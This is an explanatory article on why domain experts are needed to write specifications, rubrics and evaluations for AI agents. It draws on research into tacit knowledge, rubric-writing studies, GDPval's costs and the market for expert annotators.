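# Domain experts as the scarce input for writing specifications and evaluations for AI agents

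## What experts contribute to an agent's instructions and tests

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, search and software. Programmers adopted agents early, and businesses now want them for finance, compliance and customer support as well. Before a business can trust an agent with such work, somebody has to write a specification and an evaluation. The specification states what the agent should do, how, and within what limits. The evaluation is a set of tasks with a method for scoring how well the agent does them.

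An agent's instructions and tests both depend on domain experts, people with working experience of the profession, such as accounts clerks, tax lawyers or ward nurses. A programmer can build the software around an agent without knowing much about invoices, but will not know which invoices an experienced clerk would refuse to pay. Expert time is also hard to get. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls human grading the gold standard but describes it as expensive, slow and often dependent on access to many experts.

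Even a good specification needs tests. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how the agent should treat edge cases. A test task with a definite pass or fail forces them to choose. Tests can be wrong too. In one flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the test counted this as a failure. Nobody could work out from the policy and the test alone whether an airline would want its agent to use that loophole, but someone who has worked for one would probably know.

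Many tasks have no single right answer to test for. For these, evaluators score each piece of work with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Each criterion is one line, which a grader usually marks as met or not met. A rubric is part of an evaluation, but it also partly serves as a specification, because its writer has to decide what good work contains to write each line.

### An invented example: paying supplier invoices

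In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sets up an agent to approve supplier invoices, and the specification's only payment rule is to pay if the invoice matches the purchase order within 2%. The clerks who did the job before had two habits that nobody wrote down. They approved invoices that exceeded the 2% limit because the carrier had added a freight surcharge. And before paying a supplier whose bank details had changed, they phoned the supplier, even if every figure matched, because a new account number can mean that someone is impersonating the supplier.

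Suppose a company orders $10,000 of steel brackets and the supplier invoices it for $10,450, including $450 for freight. The agent finds a 4.5% difference and refuses to pay. The supplier complains and a clerk overrides the refusal, which takes 15 minutes and loses the company a little goodwill. The next invoice is for exactly $10,000 but has a new account number. The agent pays it and logs a perfect match. If the account change was fraudulent, the money is probably gone.

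| Invoice (invented), against an order for $10,000 | Agent that follows only the rule | Experienced clerk | Agent's result on a test written from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,100, nothing unusual | Pays | Pays | Pass |
| $10,450, of which $450 is freight | Refuses | Pays | Pass |
| $10,000, new bank details | Pays | Telephones the supplier first | Pass |

The last column is worrying because, if whoever writes the tests consults only the written rule, the agent passes every test and the company doesn't learn about the two cases the agent gets wrong. Both cases are tacit exceptions, where practitioners depart from the written rule but nobody has written the departure down. An expert has to supply each exception both as an instruction and as a test case.

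Real accounts offices also rely on unwritten practice. In the summer of 1979, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied one that handled payments for a large corporation. Her paper *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) compares the official procedure with how a clerk and her supervisor handled one overdue bill. The procedure was simple: match the invoice with the purchase order and the receiving report, audit the prices, quantities and tax, pay the bill, and file everything together. But the purchase order for this bill was missing. The receiving report showed eight items delivered, while the file held paid invoices for only two.

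The clerk noticed that one of those invoices was a second page without a first, and that its $117 of tax was too much for the single item listed. The missing page therefore had to cover four more items. Her supervisor told her to phone the supplier and offer to pay the company's overdue bill in exchange for the missing page.

Suchman concluded that office procedures specify an outcome and leave staff to work out how to reach it, and that fully automating such work was neither possible nor desirable. Four decades later, the conclusion about automation looks too strong for the arithmetic, which a current agent with access to the files could probably do. It holds up better for the telephone call, because the procedure's steps don't include bargaining with a supplier.

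### Why experts leave things out

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in their work but does not, or cannot readily, put into words. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that a cyclist can ride perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance.

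Polanyi's remark covers problems that differ greatly in difficulty for someone writing an agent's instructions. Some knowledge stays unspoken only because nobody asked for it. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or the expert may not realise what the other person needs to know. Both habits in the invented invoice example are like this. A clerk could explain the telephone call in a sentence, but the engineer has no reason to ask about it and the clerk assumes that everybody knows.

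The most common kind of tacit knowledge may well be things people have merely failed to notice. The physician Stephen Henry and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, then interviewed the doctors and patients with the recordings in front of them. Henry reports in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* that most of the comments concerned things people had merely failed to notice during the visit. Clinic conversations differ from accountancy, so this is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to think that a good question can bring out much tacit knowledge.

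Practice makes other knowledge automatic, so experts stop noticing that they use it. *Fundamental underpinnings of simulation education* (2021), a paper on medical training, defines this automation as processing that bypasses working memory, the small store that holds what people are consciously thinking about. A clerk with twenty years' experience may hesitate over an invoice before she knows why, and if asked, she will give only part of the reason and may get some of it wrong. According to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* (2023), clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies, and they may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. Experts also can't simply watch themselves work, because, as Polanyi observed, paying close attention to the parts of a skill disrupts the performance. Interviewers have methods for drawing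 out this knowledge, but they take longer than a questionnaire.

Finally, some knowledge is hard to put into words even when the expert tries. Polanyi's example is medical students, who learn the symptoms of diseases from textbooks but cannot use that knowledge until they have practised at the bedside. Collins argues that the hardest cases involve knowledge held by a group. Engineers can mechanise much of what a master baker does, he says, but not the judgement of how far a finished product may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective. Deciding whether a legal memo is good enough to send to a client seems to take the same sort of judgement, and anyone who evaluates a legal agent has to capture it.

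Collins wisely said only that such knowledge could not be made explicit "as far as we can foresee". Henry, explaining the theory, thought it probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably identify a rash appearing in different shapes on different parts of the body. Image models now learn to recognise skin conditions from labelled photographs, without anyone writing out the rule. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that learn from experts' decisions and then put the underlying knowledge into words. An agent can therefore learn from examples what nobody could explain to it, but experts still have to produce the examples.

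### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers ran into these difficulties half a century ago, when they began to build expert systems, which reason from if-then rules supplied by a human specialist. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) described PUFF, an expert system that his group at Stanford had developed with a San Francisco hospital to diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. The reasoning software took little work because the engineers reused an earlier system, MYCIN, after removing its rules about infectious diseases.

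PUFF ran on 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. Engineers extracted them from a lung physiologist with the help of 100 selected patient cases. They would add rules, run more cases and review the results with the expert, who was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated to see wrong diagnoses follow logically from the rules so far. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses roughly 90% to 100% of the time. The process took less than 50 hours with the expert, which is very little, though PUFF covered only one kind of test at one laboratory.

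Feigenbaum explained the need for an interviewer much as Polanyi had described knowledge. The expert is willing to share how he performs but can't, because he "knows more than he is aware of knowing." As industry adopted expert systems in the 1980s, their builders found that getting knowledge out of people was a bigger obstacle than the software, and they called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. In 1986, two researchers planned a workshop on it for about 40 specialists and received about 120 papers.

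### What a model that knows the textbooks still lacks

The builders of an expert system had to put in everything it knew, down to the meaning of each measurement. A current language model has already learned the textbooks, the published standards and much of the commentary on them, so nobody needs to explain to it what a purchase order is. It lacks what people have rarely or never written down: how a particular office does things, when its staff break their own rules, and how good a piece of work must be before they would put their names to it.

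Models that do well on bar exam questions frequently invent answers about local statutes and lower courts' procedural rules, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). The studies behind that finding predate the newest models, and better search should close part of the gap because statutes are published. Search helps less with business routines. Companies rarely record these in formal documents, according to *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026), and an agent built without them may automate the obvious steps of a task but miss its constraints and edge cases.

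The most direct evidence on current models comes from *Era by Eon* (2026), a September test of agents on company data. With tools for running code, the strongest models answered nearly every question they could settle by computation. They passed only some of eight other questions, which required knowing which records the company relied on and which rule applied to them. In one of the eight, a field in the customer database identified the authoritative source, and Claude Fable 5.1 found it in every run. In two others, nothing identified the source. To answer one of these two, the agent had to notice that only one sales proposal had a price guarantee covering the date of signing. Twelve agents answered these two questions correctly only once in a combined 72 runs. The four strongest agents made fewer tool calls on them than on any other question and never declined to answer. This is consistent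 with an agent reading the record named in the question, finding a plausible value and stopping.

The test had only eight questions, and the data contained clues, so a model that checked the data more skeptically could do better without an expert's help. The invented invoice example might offer no clues, since payment records don't necessarily show that a clerk phoned first. More encouragingly, *Era by Eon* describes the missing knowledge as small and suggests that a written store could record these otherwise hidden facts.

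People who know the work have to think of writing these exceptions down in advance, because the agent may not ask about them. *PRAXIS* (2026) analyses a coding agent that did not know about two undocumented agreements on how parts of a software system had to work together. The agent never looked for them, and its reasoning showed no sign that it noticed a gap. It submitted well-formed code with full confidence, and the code failed every test. A new employee in that position might have asked a colleague.

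### Why professional work needs rubrics

That coding agent's failure was visible because somebody could run its code. Software is unusually easy to test automatically. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, gives an agent a reported problem from a public software project and then runs the project's test suite on the agent's solution. The agent passes if its solution fixes the failing tests without breaking any that passed before.

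Graders can't test a due diligence report, which investigates a company that someone wants to buy, by running it as they would code. Anthropic points out that what counts as comprehensive or well sourced differs between such a report, a market scan and a scientific report, and experts may disagree about whether any one of them is thorough enough. A rubric makes this work gradable by breaking the overall judgement into criteria that a grader can check one at a time. The grader is often a model judge, a language model that scores another model's work, and Anthropic advises frequently checking its scores against those of human experts.

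Evaluators also apply rubrics to code when they care about its quality beyond whether it works, and programs can check parts of plenty of other professional work. In the invented invoice example, a short script could search the payment records for money sent to a new account before anyone had confirmed the change. Evaluators would need a rubric to judge whether the agent's letter about a disputed surcharge was clear, and courteous enough to keep the supplier. Anthropic recommends automatic checks wherever possible, which is sensible because they take little effort to run and give the same answer every time. But a programmer who had never heard about the clerks' telephone calls would have no reason to write the payment script.

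## Deciding which parts need an expert: experts, lay people and models compared

Most criteria in a rubric don't need an expert to write them. In the invented invoice example, anyone could write that a letter to a supplier must quote the right invoice number, and so could a language model. It would probably take an experienced clerk to add the requirement for a telephone call about new bank details. A company with little expert time therefore needs some idea of which criteria only an expert would supply.

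### What each group writes

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked three groups to write criteria for the same tasks. The experts were five registered dietitians, averaging twelve years' experience, and five licensed mathematics teachers, averaging eight. Of the ten lay users, five had consulted a dietitian or nutritionist and five had been helped by a tutor or teaching assistant. The third group was five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

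Each field had three tasks. In nutrition, a model had to give advice about breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and losing weight. In mathematics, it had to give a student a hint, respond to a student's mistake and explain a concept. Participants spent about ten minutes on each task writing criteria from the prompt alone. They then read three answers by different models and spent about fifteen minutes revising their criteria or adding new ones. The five models went through the same two steps.

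The dietitians set numerical limits that weren't in the prompt. One required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. A lay user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model's criterion was a detailed assessment of the added sugar and its potential impact, which an answer could provide and still recommend the wrong cereal.

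Dietitians also wanted the adviser to ask questions, since correct advice may fail if it ignores what a person has already tried. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each that called for follow-up questions, while the lay users and the models wrote none. The models averaged ten criteria on dietary information, twice as many as the dietitians, but these mostly restated the prompt.

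Lay users thought about whether they could use the answer, so they asked for plain language, affordable food and clear headings. In both fields they wrote criteria about layout from the start, while the experts wrote none until they had seen the answers. An evaluation written only by experts might therefore pass advice that is correct but hard to read.

Ten experts in two fields is a small sample. The models are more than two years old and were given a deliberately minimal prompt. Current models would probably write more specific criteria. Szymanski and colleagues also never tested whether the experts' criteria led to more accurate scores, and a precise threshold can be wrong even though it looks more expert than a vague one.

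### Criteria change once people see outputs

Evaluators often revise their criteria as they read outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this criteria drift. In the study, nine industry practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria and turned them into automatic checks. They graded the outputs of a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets.

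Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, had required every name to be a proper noun, but relaxed this to most names after seeing how often the model failed to do this. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant, who had to decide for the first time whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable after noticing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike".

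In the hashtag case, the participant seems to have needed an example to work out a preference. The proper-noun case is more worrying because the standard moved towards what the model could manage. Both could happen in the invented invoice example. A clerk who reads fifty of the agent's decisions might usefully remember a supplier that always bills freight separately. She might also get used to seeing the agent pay new accounts without a call, and decide that the call only matters for large sums.

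Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because they depend on the outputs, and a new model produces new outputs. Their study can't show this, since it followed only nine developers for at most 40 minutes each. But if they're right, a company can't pay an expert once and consider the rubric finished.

Szymanski and colleagues also saw drift, and found that experts and models responded differently to the same answers. When one answer recommended paleo and carb-cycling diets for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion forbidding both, but the models didn't flag the problem. The models tended to write criteria describing what the answers already contained, and such criteria are poor at revealing what is missing.

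The models' criteria sometimes contradicted the experts'. A dietitian didn't want the answer to use the term "glycemic index", but a model's criterion required the answer to explain it. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps, which would reward a tutor for doing the student's homework.

Seeing the answers influenced the experts too. All three groups began to write criteria about features they had just seen, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The dietitians, who had written no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, averaged 4.2 each after seeing the answers. Some of that change is surely an improvement, but Szymanski and colleagues ask how much is real refinement and how much is fitting the criteria to three particular answers.

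They recommend getting experts' criteria before showing them any outputs, then having them check outputs for errors and omissions if the budget allows. Some of Shankar's participants preferred the opposite order, and one thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. An expert can get most of the benefits of both orders by writing a short list of criteria before reading outputs. Keeping that original list means that anyone who later relaxes a criterion has to do so openly.

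### Do human criteria give better verdicts?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested what Szymanski and colleagues had left open. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, and a model judge has to pick the answer in each pair that people had already chosen as better. The team kept pairs that could mislead a careless judge, for instance because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confidently worded.

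Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each task from the instruction, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions into a list of two to ten yes-or-no criteria. Each judge then worked in three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human over own |
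|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

With two more judges included, the gain ranged from 22 to 28 points and was usually close to 27. Because the judge stayed the same, the difference comes from the criteria. Extra computing didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics of its own and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Human rubrics didn't bring any judge to 100%, partly because judges sometimes identified that an answer had failed an essential criterion and chose it anyway.

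One task shows how a model's rubric goes wrong. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that makes up a rate of 3% over one that asks the user.

*RubricBench* measures this kind of mismatch with two numbers. Rubric recall is the share of the human criteria that the model's rubric covers, and hallucination rate is the share of the model's criteria that match nothing in the human rubric.

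Suppose that in the invented invoice example a clerk writes four criteria for a letter disputing a freight surcharge. The letter should name the invoice and the amount, cite the freight terms in the purchase order, ask for the carrier's receipt, and promise to pay the undisputed part on time. A model writes five criteria for the same letter. The letter should name the invoice and the amount, ask for supporting documents, have a subject line, stay under 200 words, and thank the supplier. The model covers two of the clerk's four criteria, so its recall is 50%. Three of its five criteria match none of the clerk's, so its hallucination rate is 60%.

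"Hallucination" is a harsh word for a criterion about thanking the supplier, which may be sensible. But the three surplus criteria still do harm. If all the criteria count equally, a letter that met only those three would score 60% on the model's rubric and zero on the clerk's.

Zhang and colleagues examined five automatic methods, which covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. The method that covered the most human criteria started from broad categories that people had written.

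The 27 points are better evidence for the value of careful human criteria than for the value of professional experience. General chat makes up 36.5% of the benchmark, coding 23.9%, and science and mathematics 23.8%. *RubricBench* calls its annotators experts, but a careful person in any job could have spotted the missing interest rate.

The pairs are also harder than usual. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one judge on three more general benchmarks. The judge averaged 87.0% without a rubric, and writing its own rubrics lowered this to 78.5%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, also warns that a bad rubric can be worse than none. A team that can't get decent criteria may do better to let the judge compare answers directly.

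### Evidence from professional tasks

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics written by professionals with rubrics generated by a model for the same tasks in law, finance, health and other fields. They scored eight models' answers to each task with both rubrics and measured how similarly the two ranked the answers, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

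The method averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, better than the alternatives tested. It reached 0.516 in law and finance but only 0.388 in health, where physicians had written the criteria. It got these scores even though the generator received experts' step-by-step reasoning for the law and finance tasks and physicians' example answers for the health tasks.

A low correlation doesn't show which rubric is right, and two physicians' rubrics might not match closely either. The team works at Handshake AI, which has a commercial interest in expert work, and the model it used to generate rubrics, GPT-5.1, is no longer a leading one. The team advises that human experts always review the generated rubrics. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that showing a model the human rubrics for similar questions improved the ones it wrote, but they still fell short of human rubrics.

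*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics on work that people were correcting themselves. Thirty people each worked with an agent on 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or turning data into charts. The agent produced a draft, and the person sent comments or edited the file directly until satisfied. Meanwhile, a model turned these corrections into criteria, which the person could amend. The paper calls this set of criteria an evolved rubric.

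They then scored the agents' first drafts, before any corrections. On rubrics that a model had written from the task instruction, the drafts averaged 98.3% for writing and 88.7% for data visualization. On the evolved rubrics, they averaged 82.3% and 66.4%. A company that relied on the model's rubric would have concluded that its writing agent was almost perfect, even though users were still rewriting its drafts.

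The comparison is somewhat circular. The evolved criteria came from corrections to the same drafts, so the drafts were bound to fall short of them. But the finished versions scored highly on all three kinds of rubric, which suggests that the evolved criteria reflected real faults and weren't just impossible to meet.

The third kind was a rubric that people had written on their own. It caught about as many failures as the evolved rubric on writing tasks, but in data visualization the evolved rubric caught 17.9% more. This isn't a fair test of what people can do unaided, because each person wrote a single general rubric to cover all the tasks in their field, while the evolved rubrics were specific to each task.

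### Learning criteria from people's choices

A model can write rubrics much closer to human ones if it learns from enough human choices. Sun and colleagues started with 36,591 examples from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people had marked the better of two answers. For each pair, they asked a model for criteria that would distinguish the two answers. They argue that models usually write poor rubrics by describing a good answer in general terms, such as "clear" and "complete", that fit the worse answer almost as well.

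The method collects these criteria in a bank of about a thousand and learns how much weight each one deserves. It then returns to the pairs that it still gets wrong or only just gets right, invents further answers that are nearly good enough, and looks for criteria that separate those too. After three rounds, the bank is fixed. For a new task, the method picks six criteria and adds up their verdicts:

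F = Σ αᵢ × wᵢ × zᵢ

Here z represents which answer a criterion favours and how strongly, w is the criterion's general weight, and α is its relevance to the task. The sign of F determines which answer wins.

With this method, the judge scored 82.8% on *RubricBench*, against 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. When Sun and colleagues kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the weights, which the method had learned from people's choices.

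The learned rubrics matched the human total, but the two differed on which answer was better for 26.8% of pairs, and each was right about half the time on those pairs. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, the learned criteria scored a tidy list of suggestions higher, while the human rubric scored the answer with the revised text higher because one of its criteria required it. The learned criteria trailed the human ones most on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

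HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of *RubricBench*. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the people who made the choices may still have had similar tastes, which would make the method look better than it is. Lack of data would be a bigger obstacle in a specialized field. Few accounts offices have tens of thousands of paired decisions with the better one marked, so experts would have to mark them. Choosing between two letters is quicker than explaining what a good letter contains, so this could still save a lot of expert time if a few hundred pairs were enough, but the study doesn't show whether they would be.

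Models without such data have made less progress. A later method by Tkachenko and colleagues, which used no preference labels, agreed with people on 59.8% of *RubricBench* pairs, even among only those its rubrics clearly separated.

### Would crowdworkers do?

Crowdworkers, people paid per task or hour on an online platform, would be cheaper than experts. None of the studies above had both groups write rubrics for the same professional task, so they don't show how much a company would lose by hiring crowdworkers instead.

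Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing experts with lay people. They suspect that the rubrics people wrote themselves did worse in data visualization because "general human workers" wrote them, while doctoral students in computer science wrote the ones for abstracts. But they also say they recruited the visualization group for its substantial experience in data analysis. The two groups also did different tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence that expertise made the difference.

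Research on labelling data has a similar problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) compares models with experts in specialized fields but leaves out crowdworkers, partly because they might not label such material well. That assumption is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) did have five crowdworkers and three experts label the same 498 online discussions. The experts were the paper's own authors, who had trained on the labelling platform and knew the guidelines well, which is a different qualification from having practised a profession.

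Crowdworkers widely use language models when a task asks them to produce text, according to an earlier study cited in *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025). A company that pays crowdworkers to write criteria may therefore be paying human rates for criteria a model wrote. Crowdworkers seem better suited to reporting whether an output is clear, provided they resemble the people who will use it. The lay users in Szymanski's study had all sought the kind of help they were judging.

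### A rule for dividing the work

For each criterion, a team can ask what someone would have to know to write it.

| What the writer has to know | Whom to ask | Criterion for the invented invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| The task as stated, and published rules | A model, with a person to delete what doesn't matter | The letter quotes the invoice number and the amount |
| What it's like to use the output | The people who will use it | A purchasing manager can quickly see why the agent refused to pay |
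| Limits, exceptions and what to leave out | An expert, before seeing outputs | The agent accepts a bill over the 2% limit if freight explains the excess |
| When to stop, ask or refuse | An expert, before seeing outputs | The agent doesn't pay a new account until someone has phoned the supplier |
| Faults that nobody predicted | An expert reading a sample of outputs | The agent doesn't pay a credit note as if it were a bill |

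Models are cheap, fast and good at routine criteria. In Shankar's study, eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, though they usually deleted some and added one or two. Having a person choose the criteria improved results in a separate test on product descriptions. A fully automatic system produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad outputs. When a person chose the criteria, four checks caught 73%, with the same rate of false alarms.

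Users are the best judges of whether they can follow an output, and asking them takes little extra work if the company is already testing the product with them. Szymanski and colleagues recommend collecting users' criteria during those tests. People often go to a dietitian or a lawyer because they can't judge correctness themselves, so users are a poor source of criteria about it.

Experts should write the limits and exceptions because lay people and models tend to leave them out. The case for having experts also decide when an agent should stop, ask or refuse is based partly on *RubricBench*'s safety tasks, where a good answer may be a refusal. Judges got between 25% and 39% of these tasks right with model-written rubrics, which is worse than guessing, and about 90% with human-written ones. Those tasks didn't require professional knowledge, but knowing when to refuse an invoice does.

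Some criteria could go to more than one group. The dietitian who banned the term "glycemic index" was concerned about readability, and a user might have raised the same point. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask who would notice a mistake. In the invented example, a supplier will complain about a refused freight surcharge, but nobody may notice a payment to a fraudster until the real supplier asks for its money. The expert should therefore write the criterion about new accounts, even if a model has already suggested something similar.

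Even a short session with an expert may be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash chose the better answer 58.0% of the time with a complete rubric it had written itself, 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight human criteria. Nobody has shown that the same holds for invoices, but a clerk with half an hour to spare could start with the two checks she would never skip.

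## Finding, vetting and paying experts

A manufacturer can consult its own accounts clerk for half an hour at very little cost. An AI company that wants to test its models on law, nursing and finance has no such experts on staff, so it has to recruit outsiders, check that they know the work, and pay them by the hour.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of finding, vetting and paying experts at scale. It describes a benchmark of the same name that OpenAI built from real professional work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the finished work that a professional produced in response.

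For GDPval, OpenAI accepted only people with at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those accepted averaged 14 years' experience. Experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average, with revisions between reviews. GDPval still leaves out work that relies heavily on tacit knowledge.

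### What the hours cost

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average task takes an expert seven hours. Doing all 1,320 tasks once would take 9,240 hours, or more than four and a half years for one person working full time.

Grading takes more expert hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts compared unlabeled work from models and a human professional. The study tested seven models. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three experts graded each output, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour.

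The table shows the cost of these hours at two rates. The lower rate, $50, is close to the median US wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used in their estimates, which they say probably understate what such experienced people cost. The higher rate, $150, is near what better-paying platforms advertise for professionals.

| Work | Hours | At $50 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing 1,320 tasks once, at 7 hours each | 9,240 | $462,000 | $1,386,000 |
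| Reviewing them five times, at an assumed 30 minutes per review | 3,300 | $165,000 | $495,000 |
| Grading one model, at 1 hour per comparison | 1,980 | $99,000 | $297,000 |
| Grading seven models | 13,860 | $693,000 | $2,079,000 |

These figures are rough. Experts based the tasks on work from their own careers, so some may have adapted existing files, in which case OpenAI paid for fewer hours. The average is also uncertain. GDPval's summary table gives a mean of 8.63 hours, which would bring the total to about 11,400 hours. A few very long tasks pull the mean up: the median task took four hours and the longest took 605. Leaving out the longest tasks would save the most money, but it would also make the models look more capable, because they did best on tasks of under two hours.

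The grading figures may be too high, because graders could rank several outputs in one sitting. If each grader had ranked one output from each of the seven models together, the study would have needed 1,980 sittings instead of 13,860, though each would have lasted longer. But experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, so an hour is too low an estimate for anyone who grades a task only once.

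Grading is expensive because a company that relies on human graders has to pay them again for every new model, while it pays to build the tasks only once. OpenAI trained an automatic grader to avoid this recurring expense, though it still recommends using people. Rubrics can also reduce the expense by letting experts do much of their judging in advance, at least until the outputs change enough to need new criteria.

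### Smaller projects

Most evaluations are much smaller than GDPval. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) has 120 PowerPoint tasks. Language models drafted a rubric for each task, including the code for its checks. Six people then revised the drafts, swapped them and revised again. The rubrics took about 150 hours of human work, or 75 minutes per task. The total would cost about $7,500 at $50 an hour and $22,500 at $150.

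Each rubric took 75 minutes, even though many of the tasks take a person less than five. The reviewers tried each rubric on attempts at different stages of completion to make sure it gave sensible partial credit. The work also required familiarity with PowerPoint, which is far easier to find than 14 years of professional experience.

Projects that test longer professional work need more expert time per task. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median task in GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks made by the data company Snorkel AI, took an expert 4.0 hours. The figure for GDPval's public tasks is 2.34 hours. If the GDPWorks mean were also four hours, doing every task once would take 332 hours. The total is probably higher, since a few long tasks usually raise the mean above the median.

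The 2.34 hours is surprising, because GDPval's table gives a median of five hours for the same public tasks. Experts reported the GDPval times themselves and reviewers corrected them, while Zeinali and colleagues describe theirs as recorded times. People may overestimate how long their work takes, or may work faster when somebody is timing them. A team planning an evaluation should time a few tasks before it budgets for hundreds.

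Expert-written tasks can also become less useful once they are public, because a model may see them in training and a good score then no longer means much. For this reason, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) released only three of its 70 spreadsheet tasks. Professionals in 13 fields wrote the requests, and the rubrics contain 791 criteria, about 11 per task. The best model met every criterion for a task in only 38.3% of attempts. The team works for Surge AI, which sells experts' work to AI companies and so benefits if models still have a lot to learn from it.

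### Who sells expert hours

AI companies usually buy expert hours through intermediaries. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Their contractors write the rubrics that AI companies use to train and evaluate models, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

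Nobody has good statistics on the size of this market. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI companies spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for most of that spending.

Mercor has grown especially fast. In November 2025 it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per contractor per day, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. Most contractors must be working short hours, earning much less than the headline rates, or both.

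The headline rates are high. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms are recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that a civil rights attorney could earn $400 an hour in October. But platforms differ enormously in what they offer people in the same field. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives each platform's median hourly rate, based on advertisements the job board collected from 7 November to 4 December 2026.

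| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10.0 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Part of the spread comes from platforms hiring in different countries. But the median across law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was still $300 at Surge AI and only $24 at Volga Partners. The jobs surely differ too, since "finance" could mean a hedge fund manager or a bookkeeper. A company that sets its budget by profession alone could be wrong by a factor of ten.

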